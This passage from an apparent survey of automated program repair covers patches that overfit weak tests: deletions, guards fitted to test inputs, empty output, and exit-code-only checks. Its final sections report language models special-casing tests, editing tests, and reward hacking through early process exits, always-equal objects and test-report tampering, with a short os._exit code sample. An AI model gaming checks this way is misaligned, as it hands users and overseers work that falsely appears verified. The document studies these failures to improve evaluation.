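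Repairs by language models can also fix a vulnerability but break a feature. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, DeepSeek-V3 wrote 12 patches that passed the security tests but failed the functionality tests. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested agents on vulnerabilities in applications that use a language model. Of the failed repairs, 11.3% to 24.8% blocked the attack but broke legitimate behaviour, while 27.1% to 44.4% preserved the behaviour but left the vulnerability open. These figures do not separate deletions from other kinds of damage, and they include only cases that the functionality tests caught.

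### A deletion justified by the protocol

The retrospective has a stronger example in openldap, a directory server that organisations use for internal phone lists and similar records. An attacker could crash it with a malformed request. Parts of a request are labelled with numbers called tags, and GenProg's repair removed the loop that read long tags. The patched server can handle only 127 tags, but the protocol defines only about 30, so Le Goues and colleagues conclude that it behaves the same in practice as the version with the developers' fix.

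This argument does not depend on a sample of traffic. If the server only ever has to handle the defined tags, the patch is right for every input that matters, and will remain so unless the protocol adds tags past 127. Passing the tests did not establish this, because they were only the first 25 seconds of openldap's test suite. It took knowledge of the protocol.

### What deletions revealed about Java tests

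Ginelli and colleagues asked whether a deletion could be useful to developers even when it was wrong. They began with 4,105 failed builds recorded by Repairnator, a bot that monitors open-source Java projects and tries to repair their failures. They excluded 2,187 builds that no longer failed on exactly one test when rerun, for example because the project would not build or the tests now passed. They then ran the Java version of Kali on the remaining 1,918 builds.

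The researchers let the tool continue after its first success, and it found 129 deletions that passed the tests, across 52 builds. They then tried to find the developers' fix for each build and worked out why each deletion had passed the tests. They counted a deletion as correct only if it was identical or equivalent to the developers' fix.

| Why the deletion passed | Builds with a failed assertion | Builds with a crash | Total |
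|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion was correct | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The tests were too weak | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| The test itself was wrong | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| The test skipped its decisive check | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| The test was flaky | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| **Total** | **28** | **24** | **52** |

In one build with weak tests, a program that fetches web pages received the wrong status code. The tool found six ways to stop the program from setting the request's headers. All six passed because each produced the expected status code and the test checked nothing else.

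For one of the two builds with a correct deletion, the tool found two deletions that passed the tests. One removed an assignment that the developers also removed. The other removed the statement that saved data to the database. The error had occurred while saving, so it disappeared once the program stopped saving anything.

The tool's success also depended on the type of crash. It found deletions for 9 of the 124 builds that crashed because the program tried to use an object that did not exist, since removing the use removes the crash. It found a deletion for only 1 of the 241 builds that crashed because the program called a method at the wrong time. Those builds usually need the wrong call replaced with a different one, and the tool cannot add code.

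Some of the wrong deletions helped explain the failure. In one build, a developer had changed the program to trim its output but had not updated the test. The tool's patch removed the trimming, which showed that the test conflicted with the latest change. In another, the tool produced two patches for the same `if` statement, one making its condition always true and the other always false. Both passed, so the test result did not depend on that condition, and the test was probably flaky. Ginelli and colleagues suggest running a failing test several times before accepting a patch, which would screen out many flaky failures.

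Developers had fixed 19 of the 52 builds by changing the tests or their data, and 14 by changing the program. The researchers found no fix for the other 19. They take these counts as evidence that a successful deletion is a good sign of a problem in the tests. But they did not look up the developers' fixes for builds where the tool found no deletion, so it is unclear whether developers changed the tests less often in those.

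Ginelli and colleagues also say that developers can always learn something interesting from a deletion. They reached this view by studying the patches, often alongside the developers' fix. They did not measure whether a patch speeds up a developer who still has to find the bug.

### Deletions as pointers to the bug

Qi and colleagues also thought that wrong deletions could be useful, mainly for locating the bug. Kali found plausible but incorrect patches for 24 of the C defects. In 13, Kali changed the same line as the developers. In 5 it changed the same function, between 10 and 119 lines away, and in another 5 it changed a different function connected to the developers' change, for instance because both used the same data. Only the lighttpd configuration patch gave no useful information.

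The Java results were less encouraging. In 8 of the 14 builds where developers had changed the program itself, the deletion was in a completely different place from their change. Fourteen builds are too few for a precise estimate, and the two groups defined a connection differently. Still, a deletion seems to indicate which behaviour is involved more reliably than which line needs changing.

A wrong suggestion can also mislead. The retrospective by Le Goues and colleagues cites a 2024 study in which correct repair suggestions greatly improved people's chances of fixing a bug, while overfitting ones reduced them by less. Showing people suggestions is therefore worthwhile if the tool is often right, but Kali and its Java version seldom were. A deletion might do less harm if the tool presented it as a clue rather than a proposed fix.

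### How the same edit can be right or wrong

Removing PHP's obsolete check was the correct fix. In lighttpd, removing a check was at best a stopgap that let the server start. Kali's libtiff patch is useful to a developer because it changes the same line as the developers' fix and so shows where to look, but a system that installs it automatically reopens a known security hole. All three patches passed their tests, so judging whether a deletion is acceptable requires knowing what the check was for and whether anything still depends on it.

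## Conditions fitted to the failing test

A repair tool can also leave the failing code in place and add or change a guard that controls when it runs. Developers fix many bugs this way, for instance by checking that a pointer is not null before using it. Xuan, Martinez and colleagues (2018) report in *Nopol* that 12.5% of single-change commits in Java projects they had studied earlier updated only an `if` condition.

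The tests check a guard on only a few inputs, so a guard that singles out the failing test's input passes them just as well as one that identifies every input that triggers the bug.

### How condition synthesis works

Tools that write guards usually work backwards from the tests, a method called *condition synthesis*. Long and Rinard, in *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis*, explain how their tool SPR does this with a bug in PHP. The constructor `DatePeriod` accepts either three arguments or a single string, and PHP used the string's length to tell which it had received:

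```c
if (isostr_len) {
    // one string
} else {
    // three arguments: uses the pointer 'interval'
}
```

The call `DatePeriod(NULL)` produces a length of zero. PHP therefore took the second branch and crashed on a pointer that it had never set. One test failed because of this and 6,974 passed. SPR repaired the bug in four steps:

1. **Find a branch whose outcome matters.** SPR changed the condition to `isostr_len || c`, where `c` is a placeholder that normally returns false. It then reran the failing test with different answers from `c`. When `c` returned true the last time the program reached it, the output was right.
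2. **Record the variables.** SPR reran the failing test with that answer, and the passing tests with `c` always false. Each time the program evaluated `c`, SPR saved the values of the variables around it.
3. **Find a condition that separates the two groups.** The pointer `isostr` was never zero in the failing test, and always zero when a passing test reached `c`. This gave the condition `isostr != 0`.
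4. **Run all the tests** with the new condition in place of `c`.

The result behaves exactly like the developers' fix. The first step also saves a lot of work, because if no sequence of answers makes the failing test pass, no condition in that place can. SPR reached step 3 in fewer than 1% of the places where it tried a placeholder.

Nopol, a tool for Java, works similarly. It forces each suspicious `if` condition to be true and then false, and tries skipping other statements. If the program evaluates a condition *t* times during a test, there are 2^*t* possible sequences of outcomes. Nopol tries only the two in which the outcome never changes, while SPR tries up to 11.

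Nopol then gives the recorded values to a constraint solver, a program that looks for a solution to a set of logical formulas. Let *v*ᵢ be the values recorded the *i*-th time a test reaches the guard, and let *o*ᵢ be the outcome needed there. The solver has to find an expression *e* such that

*e*(*v*ᵢ) = *o*ᵢ for every *i*.

For a failing test, *o*ᵢ is the forced outcome that made the test pass. For a passing test, it is the outcome that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The solver first tries a single comparison, then adds logical and arithmetic operators if no simpler condition fits.

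The second rule can be too strict. In one bug, a method for shortening text always moved the starting point to the end of the string, when it should have done so only if the starting point lay beyond the end. One test passed whether or not the statement making this move ran, but Nopol still required the statement to run in that test. This requirement contradicted the correct guard, and the solver ran out of time. When Xuan and colleagues dropped the passing tests from the formula, Nopol found a guard that worked like the developers'.

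More often the formula contains too few constraints. The programs containing the 17 bugs that Nopol patched in this study had hundreds or thousands of tests, but the median patched statement ran in only one failing test and four passing ones.

### A leap-year function

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. This function leaves out the rule for centuries:

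```c
int is_leap(int year) {
    return year % 4 == 0;
}
```

Suppose the leap-year function has four tests, for 1900, 2000, 2004 and 2023, and only the test for 1900 fails. Between 1800 and 2199, the function is wrong only for 1800, 1900 and 2100.

A tool working like SPR could insert `if (c) return 0;` at the top. With `c` false, nothing changes. With `c` true, the function returns false for 1900 and the failing test passes. The recorded values are then:

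| Test | `year` | Needed value of `c` |
|---|---|---|
| Failing | 1900 | true |
| Passing | 2000 | false |
| Passing | 2004 | false |
| Passing | 2023 | false |

SPR considers conditions in which a variable equals a value it had during the tests, the negations of those conditions, and any conditions already in the nearby code. Here that makes eight candidates, and only `year == 1900` fits the table. The patch is therefore:

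```c
int is_leap(int year) {
    if (year == 1900) return 0;
    return year % 4 == 0;
}
```

The patch passes all four tests but is wrong for 1800 and 2100. SPR could not have generated the correct guard, `year % 100 == 0 && year % 400 != 0`, because its new conditions don't use the remainder operator. Nopol's operators don't include division or remainder either.

The condition `isostr != 0` in the PHP repair has the same form as these candidates, but it generalises because a zero pointer means there is no string. No similar meaning separates 1900 from 1800, but the recorded values don't show this difference between the conditions.

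A tool that can also use `<` has many more conditions to choose from. For example, "if the year is below 1950, return false" passes all four tests. It corrects 1800 and 1900, but it is wrong on 37 other years because it rejects 36 real leap years, such as 1804 and 1948, and leaves 2100 wrong. The tests would still pass with any whole number from 1901 to 2000 in place of 1950. The best of these 100 conditions is wrong on 25 years, so they all get more years wrong than the original bug did.

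A guard that returns false changes the answer only for multiples of 4, and there are 100 of those between 1800 and 2199. The tests check three of them. The patched function could return true or false for each of the other 97, so if the guard can be any condition, the function can behave in 2⁹⁷ (about 1.6 × 10²⁹) ways and still pass, only one of which is correct.

With so few tests, removing even one can let another wrong patch pass. Without the test for 2004, for example, the guard "if the year is not 2000, return false" would also pass. The function would then recognise only 2000 as a leap year and be wrong on the other 96 leap years in four centuries.

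### Incomplete fixes and new regressions

Yu and colleagues distinguish incomplete fixes from regressions. The original function is wrong on 3 of the 400 years and right on the other 397. An incomplete fix, such as the guard for 1900, leaves some of the 3 wrong, and a regression, such as the guard for years below 1950, breaks some of the 397.

| Return false if … | Wrong years fixed (of 3) | Right years broken (of 397) | Total wrong |
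|---|---|---|---|
| (no guard) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| the year is 1900 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| the year is below 1950 | 2 | 36 | 37 |
| the year is neither 2000 nor 2004 | 3 | 95 | 95 |
| the year is divisible by 100 but not by 400 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The guard for 1900 is an incomplete fix but causes no regression. The guard for years below 1950 fixes more of the original bug, but it is still incomplete and also causes a regression, which makes it far worse overall. The guard that accepts only 2000 and 2004 as leap years fixes the whole bug but causes a regression by rejecting the other 95 leap years.

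An incomplete fix of the first kind never makes an answer worse. But it makes the failing test pass, so the test suite no longer reveals the errors for 1800 and 2100.

Yu and colleagues applied the distinction to Nopol's patches for 42 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. They generated extra tests automatically, taking the expected results from the developers' fixed version of each program. The tests showed that 26 patches were wrong. Of these, 7 were only incomplete, 13 only introduced regressions, and 6 had both faults. The researchers then read the remaining 16 patches and judged 14 of them wrong too.

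Those counts probably understate how common incomplete fixes are. A generated test can reveal an incomplete fix only if its input triggers the original bug, and for 25 of the 42 bugs no generated test did. Of the 17 patches for the remaining bugs, 13 were incomplete.

### Guards that Nopol wrote

Xuan and colleagues tried Nopol on 22 bugs that developers had fixed by changing or adding a condition, a choice that favoured the tool. Nopol patched 17, and the researchers judged 13 of the patches correct, although 5 of those needed extra tests that the researchers wrote. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (Martinez, Xuan and colleagues, 2018) reports that only 5 of Nopol's 35 patches on the wider Defects4J collection were judged correct.

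One of the wrong patches was for a method that extracts the package name from the name of a Java class. The method checked for a missing name (`className == null`) but not for an empty one. Developers added a second check, `className.length() == 0`. Nopol put the second check in place of the first:

```java
if (className.length() == 0)    // was: className == null
```

The method now handles an empty name but crashes on a missing one, because Java cannot take the length of a null string. This pure regression went undetected even though 36 passing tests ran the statement, far more than for any other bug that Nopol patched in the study. Evidently none of those tests used a missing name.

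Another wrong patch took its condition directly from the test data. The faulty method looks for two points between which a mathematical function changes sign. It reports an error if the function's values at the two points, `fa` and `fb`, have the same sign, which it checked with `fa * fb >= 0.0`. The check should have been `fa * fb > 0.0`, because a product of zero means that one of the points is an exact solution. Nopol instead added the guard `-1 == b`. Xuan and colleagues explain that one of the test inputs was always −1 when the faulty code ran, so the patch used that value to control the program. Only two tests, both failing, reached the patched statement.

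Yu and colleagues ran a different version of Nopol on the same bug and got a different wrong patch. Nopol put the faulty `if` statement inside a guard that required `fa * fb < 0.0`. The `if` statement reports an error only when that product is at least zero, so the guard prevents the method from ever reporting it. Changing `<` to `!=` in the guard would have made the patch equivalent to the developers' fix.

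Martinez and colleagues list such guards among the ways Nopol removes behaviour that no test covers. SPR can also remove behaviour this way, since adding a guard that is never true has the same effect as deleting the statement it guards. Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury found in *Angelix* that many of SPR's plausible patches still deleted functionality. Martinez and colleagues found that when the tests did seem to specify the behaviour well, wrong patches tended to fit the test data instead. In their example, the failing test uses a 2 × 2 matrix and the patch works only for matrices of that size.

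A condition can look just as arbitrary and still be right. Nopol patched a stopwatch program that overwrote the pause time if a user paused the stopwatch and then stopped it. The developers fixed this by saving a stop time only while the stopwatch was running. Nopol's condition was `stopTime < STATE_RUNNING`, which compares a time with a code number for the stopwatch's state. It gives the right answer every time because the code number is 1, and `stopTime` is −1 while the stopwatch runs and a large number of milliseconds once it has been paused.

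Nopol also repaired a function that computes greatest common divisors. The function checked whether either number was zero by testing whether their product was zero. With 32-bit integers, 65,536 × 65,536 wraps around to zero, so the function returned the sum of the two numbers, 131,072, instead of 65,536. After the researchers added a test, Nopol produced a condition equivalent to "*u* is greater than −1 and at most 0, or *v* is 0", which is a roundabout but correct way to check whether either number is zero.

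In a third patch, Nopol made a piece of code depend on a setting called `escapeSingleQuote`, whereas the developers had made it depend on `escapeForwardSlash`. Xuan and colleagues count the patch as correct, but this holds only if every caller switches the two settings on and off together. Only one failing test and one passing test ran the statement, which was too few to distinguish the two settings.

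It is easy to misjudge whether a patch is correct. Xuan and colleagues describe a bug in a method for computing percentiles. They say that Nopol's first patch, which used the condition `sorted.length <= intPos`, was incorrect, and that adding tests led to a correct one, which used `length <= fpos`. But in the simplified code they print, `sorted.length` equals `length`, and `intPos` is `fpos` stored as an integer, so both conditions give the same result.

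### Choosing among the conditions that fit

When many conditions pass the tests, the patch a developer sees depends on the order the tool tries them in. *Precise Condition Synthesis for Program Repair* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis in which a defect often had hundreds or thousands of plausible patches, of which one or two were correct. SPR's search space contained a correct patch for 19 of the 69 genuine defects in the GenProg benchmark. SPR found a plausible patch for 38 defects, but the first was correct for only 11. Its successor Prophet searches the same space in an order learned from developers' past fixes, and its first plausible patch was correct for 15.

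Xiong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a method for the least common multiple, the smallest positive number that two numbers both divide. For one extreme input, the most negative 32-bit integer, the result is too large to store as a positive number. The method returned a negative number when it should have raised an error. Two tests covered the code:

- For 1 and 50, the method should return 50. This test passed.
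- For the most negative integer and 1, it should raise an error. This test failed.

The condition for raising the error must be false in the first test and true in the second. The condition `b == 1` fits, but it would make the method fail whenever the second number is 1. The condition `lcm != 50` also fits, but it would reject every result except 50. The correct condition is `lcm == Integer.MIN_VALUE`, though all three pass both tests.

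Xiong and colleagues' tool, ACS, uses information from outside the tests to choose a condition. It prefers variables computed late in the method, such as `lcm`, over the inputs used to compute them. It reads the method's documentation for the names of variables that can cause an error. It also counts how often other projects compare similarly named variables with particular values. Comparisons with the smallest possible integer are common for a variable called `lcm`, and comparisons with 50 are not. ACS produced 23 patches for Defects4J bugs, and Xiong and colleagues judged 18 correct.

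ACS can also copy the expected result from a failing test into a patch by inserting a statement that returns this result whenever some condition holds. One of its patches was `if (marker == null) return false`, where `false` came from the test. Earlier researchers had considered this technique too likely to overfit. Xiong and colleagues argue that it is safe for boundary cases, because a program's main logic doesn't handle them and programmers often return a fixed value for them.

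However, ACS recognises boundary cases by their form. It counts any condition that compares a variable with a single value as a boundary case, so `if (year == 1900) return 0` would qualify. Its main protection against such patches is its ranking of conditions, which depends on what other programmers have written. That should work well for null checks and less well for rules that few programs contain.

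### Overfitting in constraint-based repair

Some repair tools work out a specification from the tests and then use a constraint solver to construct code that meets it. The solver guarantees that a patch satisfies the specification, but this guarantee covers only what the tests check. In 2018, Le, Thung and colleagues studied such tools on two benchmarks, IntroClass and Codeflaws, varying the size and origin of the test suites, the number of failing tests and the settings of the tools. They found that these tools overfit in several different ways, much as search-based tools do.

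IntroClass suits this kind of study because each of its programs has two independent test suites, so researchers can give a repair tool one suite and check the patch with the other. It contains 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students wrote for an introductory course, including the median program described earlier. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment. Smith and colleagues built the other, mostly with an automatic tool, to exercise every branch of a model solution. The model solutions are only 13 to 24 lines long, so the benchmark is better for comparing conditions within an experiment than for predicting how often a tool will overfit on a large project.

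The students overfitted as well. They could submit their work as often as they liked and learned each time how many of the instructor's tests it passed, but they never saw the tests. Smith and colleagues found that the students' fixes still did worse on the other suite, and that the repair tools did not overfit significantly less than the students. A programmer or a tool can therefore fit a program to tests without reading them, by changing it until more tests pass.

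### Special-casing by language models

A language model that can open the test file has a more direct route. It can read that `is_leap(1900)` should be false and write a branch for 1900. It can also write down all the answers:

```c
int is_leap(int year) {
    if (year == 2000 || year == 2004) return 1;
    return 0;
}
```

This passes the four tests without computing whether a year is a leap year. It behaves exactly like the guard in the table above that exempts only 2000 and 2004, so it is wrong on 95 years.

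Anthropic described such behaviour in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the safety report published with the model. When the model worked as a coding agent, it occasionally special-cased tests to make them pass. Most often it returned the expected values directly instead of writing a general solution, though it sometimes changed the tests. It usually did this after several attempts at a general solution had failed. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during training, in which the model learned to earn the reward for passing tests without doing the task as intended.

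In condition synthesis, SPR takes the first condition on its list that passes the tests, without first looking for a general rule about leap years. The list includes `year == 1900` because `year` had that value while a test was running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, typically tried to write the general solution first and added the special case when that did not work.

The two kinds of patch also respond differently to new tests. Suppose a developer adds a test for 2100, which should be false. The guard for 1900 now fails, and so does the guard for years below 1950. None of the comparisons available to SPR fits all five tests, so SPR can no longer repair the function by inserting a guarded `return 0`. For a tool with a small set of conditions, more tests mean fewer wrong patches, and sometimes no patch at all. A model that special-cases can read the new test and add another branch:

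```c
if (year == 1900 || year == 2100) return 0;
```

The model can continue like this for any number of visible tests, but this patch would fail a hidden test for 1800.

A patch may not show how it was produced. A synthesis tool could produce `if (year == 1900) return 0` from recorded values, ACS could copy the answer from the test, and a language model could write it after reading the test file or misunderstanding the rule. Not every guard that a language model writes is a special case. In the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, models often added a condition to bypass old code where the developers had deleted it, and many of those patches may behave correctly on all inputs.

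According to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often added a comment saying that a branch was a special case for a particular test. Without such a comment, a reviewer who wants to know whether a branch was fitted to the test has to check the record of the agent's work to see whether the agent opened the test file and what it tried before writing the branch.

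## Empty output, early exits and other behaviour that weak checks accept

Repair tools also accept some patches that, unlike those fitted to the failing test, don't give the right answer even on that test. The patched program prints nothing, stops early or writes the wrong output, and the test still passes because its oracle checks something other than the answer.

Oracles are often weak because right answers take work to obtain. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, describes the oracle as the difficult part of a test because the right answer has to come from somewhere. For example, checking that `is_leap(1900)` is false requires knowing that 1900 was not a leap year, while checking that the program didn't crash requires no knowledge of calendars.

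### The sorting check

Suppose someone wants to test a sorting program on many lists without working out each answer by hand. An obvious check is that the output is in order. For an output *y* with *n* elements, this means

*y*ᵢ ≤ *y*ᵢ₊₁ for every *i* from 1 to *n* − 1.

An empty output passes because it has no neighbouring elements that could be in the wrong order. A list with one element has no neighbouring elements either, so if the input is [3,1,2], the output [7] passes even though 7 was never in the input. The output [1,1,1] also passes, because no element is greater than the next.

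These cases are common. Of the 40 lists of up to three elements in which every element is 1, 2 or 3, half are in order, but only one of those, [1,2,3], is the right answer for [3,1,2].

Checking that a sorting program's output is in order is a sensible test of human-written code, because a programmer's mistake will often leave some elements in the wrong order. But empty output also passes this check, and printing nothing is among the easiest changes for an automatic search to find. The search can delete the statement that prints the list, or make the program exit before reaching it. Weimer reported in his 2013 talk that GenProg produced a sorting program that always gave empty output.

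The check lacks a second condition, that the output is a rearrangement of the input. Every value has to appear in the output exactly as often as it does in the input. For the input [3,1,2]:

| Output | In order | Rearrangement of the input |
|---|---|---|
| [] | yes | no |
| [7] | yes | no |
| [1,1,1] | yes | no |
| [3,1,2] | no | yes |
| [1,2,3] | yes | yes |

The second condition is also too weak on its own, because a program that returns its input unchanged always meets it. For any list of numbers, only one output meets both conditions.

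With simpler additions, the check still accepts some wrong outputs. Requiring the right length rejects [] and [7] but not [1,1,1]. Also requiring the same set of values rejects [1,1,1], but still accepts [1,3,3] for the input [3,1,1], since both lists have three elements and contain only the values 1 and 3. The check therefore has to count how often each value occurs.

Tests for current AI systems have the same gap. Python's `all` function checks whether every item in a list meets a condition, and it returns true for an empty list. *ProgramGym* (2026), which builds environments for training AI agents to reproduce existing programs, rejects any test that uses `all` without also checking that the list isn't empty.

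### Exit codes and the libtiff patches

Unlike a sortedness check, many of the tests behind GenProg's published results did not examine the output. For libtiff, each test is a script that runs some of the library's tools on images. Qi and colleagues found that 73 of the 78 scripts checked only whether the tools ended with exit code zero, so a tool could write a garbled image, or no image, and still pass.

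GenProg's results included 155 patches for libtiff. Qi and colleagues ran the patched programs on the tests' own inputs and compared the results with the correct ones, and 137 of the patches gave wrong output. Most of the other two tools' libtiff patches also gave wrong output:

| Tool | Patches examined | Right on all the tests' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 155 | 18 |
| AE | 17 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 75 | 5 |

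All five of RSRepair's surviving patches were for the same defect.

Strictly speaking, the 137 patches are not plausible, because the oracle passed results *P*(*t*) that differed from *f*(*t*) on tested inputs. Because these errors occur on the tested images themselves, they provide little evidence about how well GenProg generalises from its tests. They show that the check was weaker than its author presumably intended, since people run an image tool to get the right image.

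Qi and colleagues understand that libtiff's developers wrote the scripts. For those developers, an exit code of zero was a fairly good sign of a correct image, because a tool written by people who want it to work will usually report an error if it can't produce the image. GenProg selects variants by exit code alone, so it can accept one that calls `exit(0)` early and never produces the image.

Qi and colleagues rewrote the 73 scripts to compare the image, or details such as its metadata, with the correct version. The new scripts still did not check the output fully, but they rejected every wrong patch that the tools had generated. When Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, the scripts in the public benchmark still checked only the exit code, although the benchmark's developers knew about the errors and were working on them. Those scripts could have inflated the results of any tool evaluated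 with them.

A weak check doesn't always let a wrong patch through. One of the scripts for gmp, an arithmetic library, didn't check part of the output, yet both of GenProg's gmp patches gave the right output on the tests.

Tests that check only the exit code are still common enough that *ProgramBench* (2026) and *ProgramGym* both use automatic rules to find them. *ProgramBench*, which tests whether language models can rebuild programs from scratch, gives an example from its own generated tests. The test ran a program with the option `--help` and required only an exit code of zero, so any program that runs without crashing passes, whatever its help text contains.

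### Weak oracles and missing inputs

The nullhttpd patch that disabled POST passed because no test sent a POST request, and adding such a test was enough to reject it. New inputs don't help when the oracle is too weak, since an empty output passes the order check whether the input is [3,1,2], [9,4] or any other list.

Tests for a sorting program can accept a wrong patch because their inputs are too limited or because their checks are too weak. If the tests compare the output with the correct answer but use only lists that are already sorted, a patch that returns its input unchanged passes. A test with [3,1,2] would reject it. If the tests use a thousand shuffled lists but check only that the output is in order, a patch that returns an empty list passes them all. Comparing its output with the correct answer for just one of those lists would reject it.

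An inserted `exit` can pass because of a missing input or a weak oracle, and the edit alone doesn't show which. To find out, one has to run the patched program on the existing test inputs and check the output. If the output is correct, the suite lacks an input that would expose the patch. If it is wrong, the oracle is too weak. Qi and colleagues could expose many of the wrong patches in the GenProg, RSRepair and AE results without writing a new test, because the suite already contained one whose result had not been checked properly.

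Weak oracles are also common outside program repair. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) examined 28,808 methods from 21 open-source Java projects, all of which the projects' tests ran. They removed the body of each method or, if the method had to return a value, replaced the body with a fixed return value, for example 0 in one version and 1 in another. They then reran the tests. For 2,540 methods (9%), no test failed in any version.

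The share varied from 1% to 46% between projects. It was highest for scifio, a library for scientific image formats. There, 62 of the 72 affected methods inserted metadata into medical images, and the tests did not check that metadata. The share was 21% in pdfbox, which creates PDF files. Vera-Pérez and colleagues point out that a person has to look at some of pdfbox's results to judge them, so a precise automatic check is hard to write. The same difficulty may help explain why libtiff's developers relied on exit codes.

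The researchers picked out eight faults in the tests to discuss with the developers. Only one was a missing input, and in the other seven the oracle was weak, missing or in the wrong place. One weak oracle was for a class that copies data to two places. The test wrote data and checked that the two copies were equal. When the method's body was removed, both copies were empty and therefore equal, so the test still passed. The researchers fixed the test by comparing both copies with the original data.

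Another test called a method on several pairs of names but never checked the result. When Vera-Pérez and colleagues added the missing check, they found that the first pair was wrong, which nobody had noticed because the test could not fail.

Developers don't always want to close such gaps. In three of the projects, the researchers went through 101 of the affected methods with the developers, who thought only 30 were worth further testing. This is a reasonable judgment for people who don't intend to empty a working method. It is riskier if a repair tool will use the same tests, because emptying a method is the kind of change that tools such as Kali try. The 9% is not a direct measure of how often wrong patches would pass, though, since a patch also has to make the failing test pass.

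### Checks that reward absence

Some tests check only that a bug's symptom is gone, so a program can pass them without doing its job. Weimer gave two examples in his talk: a test that passes if the program finishes within ten seconds, and one that passes if the output does not contain a particular bad string. A developer might add the first after fixing an infinite loop and the second after fixing a false error message.

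The failing test for gcd(0,55) required the program to print 55 and stop. If it had required only that the program stop within ten seconds, GenProg could have passed it by copying `exit(0)` to the start of the function. That patch would still fail a test that the original program passed, such as gcd(1071,1029), if that test compared the output with 21. A test that checks only for the absence of a symptom, such as a hang, is most likely to let a wrong patch through when the rest of the suite is equally weak.

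A limit on CPU time stops a program that is stuck in a busy loop but not one that is waiting, because it counts only the time the processor spends running the program. According to Weimer, GenProg created programs that slept forever and so escaped the tests for infinite loops. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, gives the same account. GenProg copies existing code, so the faulty programs presumably already contained a call that made them wait. Neither account names the programs, gives a number or makes clear whether GenProg accepted any sleeping program as a finished repair or only failed to stop it.

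A limit on elapsed time would stop a sleeping program, but it can also fail a correct program on a busy machine, and it doesn't catch a program that exits immediately. The table below shows which checks three useless programs would pass if each check were used alone. None of the programs prints anything. The harness eventually stops the one that sleeps, then checks its output.

| Check | Exits at once with code zero | Crashes at once | Sleeps until stopped |
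|---|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | pass | pass | pass |
| The output lacks the bad string | pass | pass | pass |
| CPU time stays under the limit | pass | pass | pass |
| The program ends within ten seconds | pass | pass | fail |
| The exit code is zero | pass | fail | fail |
| The output equals the right answer, 21 | fail | fail | fail |

The program that exits at once would still pass the first five checks combined, but one comparison with a right answer rejects it. *ProgramGym* also has a rule for this. It rejects any test that contains only negative checks, which require something not to happen.

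### Security patches that only stop the crash

Testing that a program no longer crashes is another check for absence, and a common way to judge repairs of security holes. Vulnerability reports often include a proof of concept, an input that triggers the crash. An evaluation can run the patched program on that input and accept the patch if the program doesn't crash.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. It compiles a program and then runs the result on a virtual machine. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into an array. Because of a wrong number in a condition, the compiler left the arguments of some 15-argument calls unpacked. The virtual machine then treated the first argument as the location of an array and read memory it should not have.

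The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, which let the virtual machine continue only if the first argument was an array. The reported crash disappeared, but the compiler still produced the same faulty code. Similar calls could still cause the original memory error, because other routines that read arguments had no such check. And if the first argument was an array, the virtual machine treated it as the whole argument list and silently computed a wrong answer.

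To measure how often this happens, Shen and colleagues built a benchmark of 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects and ran 11 agents on it. The top three agents passed more than 97% of the tasks when the only check was the original crashing input, and between 75% and 82% when the check added more crashing inputs. They solved about half of the tasks when the patched program also had to pass the project's unit tests and give the same results on harmless inputs as a version with a carefully checked fix. Averaged over all 11 agents, checking only the original input inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83.

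The first drop comes from new inputs with the same oracle, and the second from a stronger oracle combined with new harmless inputs. Shen and colleagues included only vulnerabilities whose proper fix lies outside the functions running at the time of the crash, which makes a patch at the crash site more likely to be wrong. The inflation might be smaller in an ordinary mix of vulnerabilities.

Wrong patches can pass broader checks too. *SoK* (2026), a review of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, compared two agents with the competitors' systems. Manual reviewers found faults in 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other, all of which had passed every automatic check. Some suppressed the crash without fixing its cause. One patched program produced wrong colours along the edges of images, which no functional test covered.

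### Early exits by language models

Companies often train language models to write code by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. The reward usually depends on passing tests. Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examined models that had learned reward hacking during such training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiments at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models.

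Both studies used coding tasks that a model could pass by ending the test process with a success code before the tests had checked anything. A solution to the gcd problem that did this might look as follows:

```python
import os

def solution(text):
    os._exit(0)                        # the whole process ends here

assert solution("1071 1029") == "21"   # never finishes
```

The oracle in this example is exact, since it compares the result with 21. But the submitted function runs in the same process as the comparison and ends that process before the comparison happens. The harness then receives an exit code of zero, which normally means that every test passed. As with libtiff, the test relies on the exit code instead of checking the answer.

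Golechha and colleagues list two other methods from Anthropic's study. In one, the solution returns an object that counts as equal to anything. This works because a Python object can define what `==` means, so the submitted code determines the result of the comparison. In the other, the solution interferes with the test harness by adding a file that changes the test report.

Golechha and colleagues described these methods to four models and told the models not to use them. All four learned to use them anyway under most training settings. The published rates combine the three methods, so they don't show how common early exits were.

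Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, counted the methods separately. They trained four small open models on 1,461 difficult programming-competition problems, using pytest, a common Python test runner, to decide the reward. They also ran each solution through a stricter check, which called the function in a separate process and compared the value it returned with the right answer. An early exit fails this check because it returns no value. Hu and colleagues counted a solution as a confirmed hack if it contained one of the three methods, passed the ordinary tests and failed the strict check.

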